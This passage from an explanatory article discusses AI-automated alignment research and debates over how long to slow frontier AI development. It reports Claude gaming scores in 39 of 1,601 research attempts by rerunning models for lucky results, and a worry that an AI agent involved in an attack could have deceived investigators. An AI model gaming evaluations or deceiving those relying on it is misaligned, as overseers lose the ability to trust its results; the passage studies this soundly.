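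Chen and colleagues note that an automated researcher has nothing to improve if no benchmark exists for a failure, and that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. They therefore suspect that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the fixes don't survive, a lesson could be lost before a single model has finished training.

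Automated researchers can also mislead the people who rely on them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually Claude had just rerun the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The Hugging Face investigators had a harder problem because they relied heavily on AI agents to read the evidence, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it deceived them, but Cotra told Axios that there is no way to confirm this.

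Another experiment is relevant to whether a weaker AI can correct a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways of improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same kind of audit, and the early version had already had some training on good behavior. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can correct a far more capable one.

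### How much time a slowdown would buy

Amodei wants to slow development rather than halt it, and Altman said he agreed on the need to slow down. Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. With an eight-month cycle and two years to start with, one extra year would raise the number of lessons from three to four, and two extra years would raise it to six. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would also use the time for testing and for understanding what happens inside models.

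*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In the meantime, Anthropic's first concrete step is voluntary and much smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

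Häggström finds the two-week wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude, for which the waits would total 12 weeks, about a third of an eight-month cycle. Two weeks may be enough to notice a fault that shows up immediately, but not one that develops gradually, as the goblins did. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, though, so it might accept longer waits later.

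Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two extra years would be far too few. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping the safety researchers. A ten-year slowdown would allow 15 lessons at eight months each. Lifland and Amodei could agree on how long a lesson takes and still disagree about how long to slow down, because Lifland doubts that people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence.

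A slowdown of many years would also be much harder to arrange. Lifland points out that America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.
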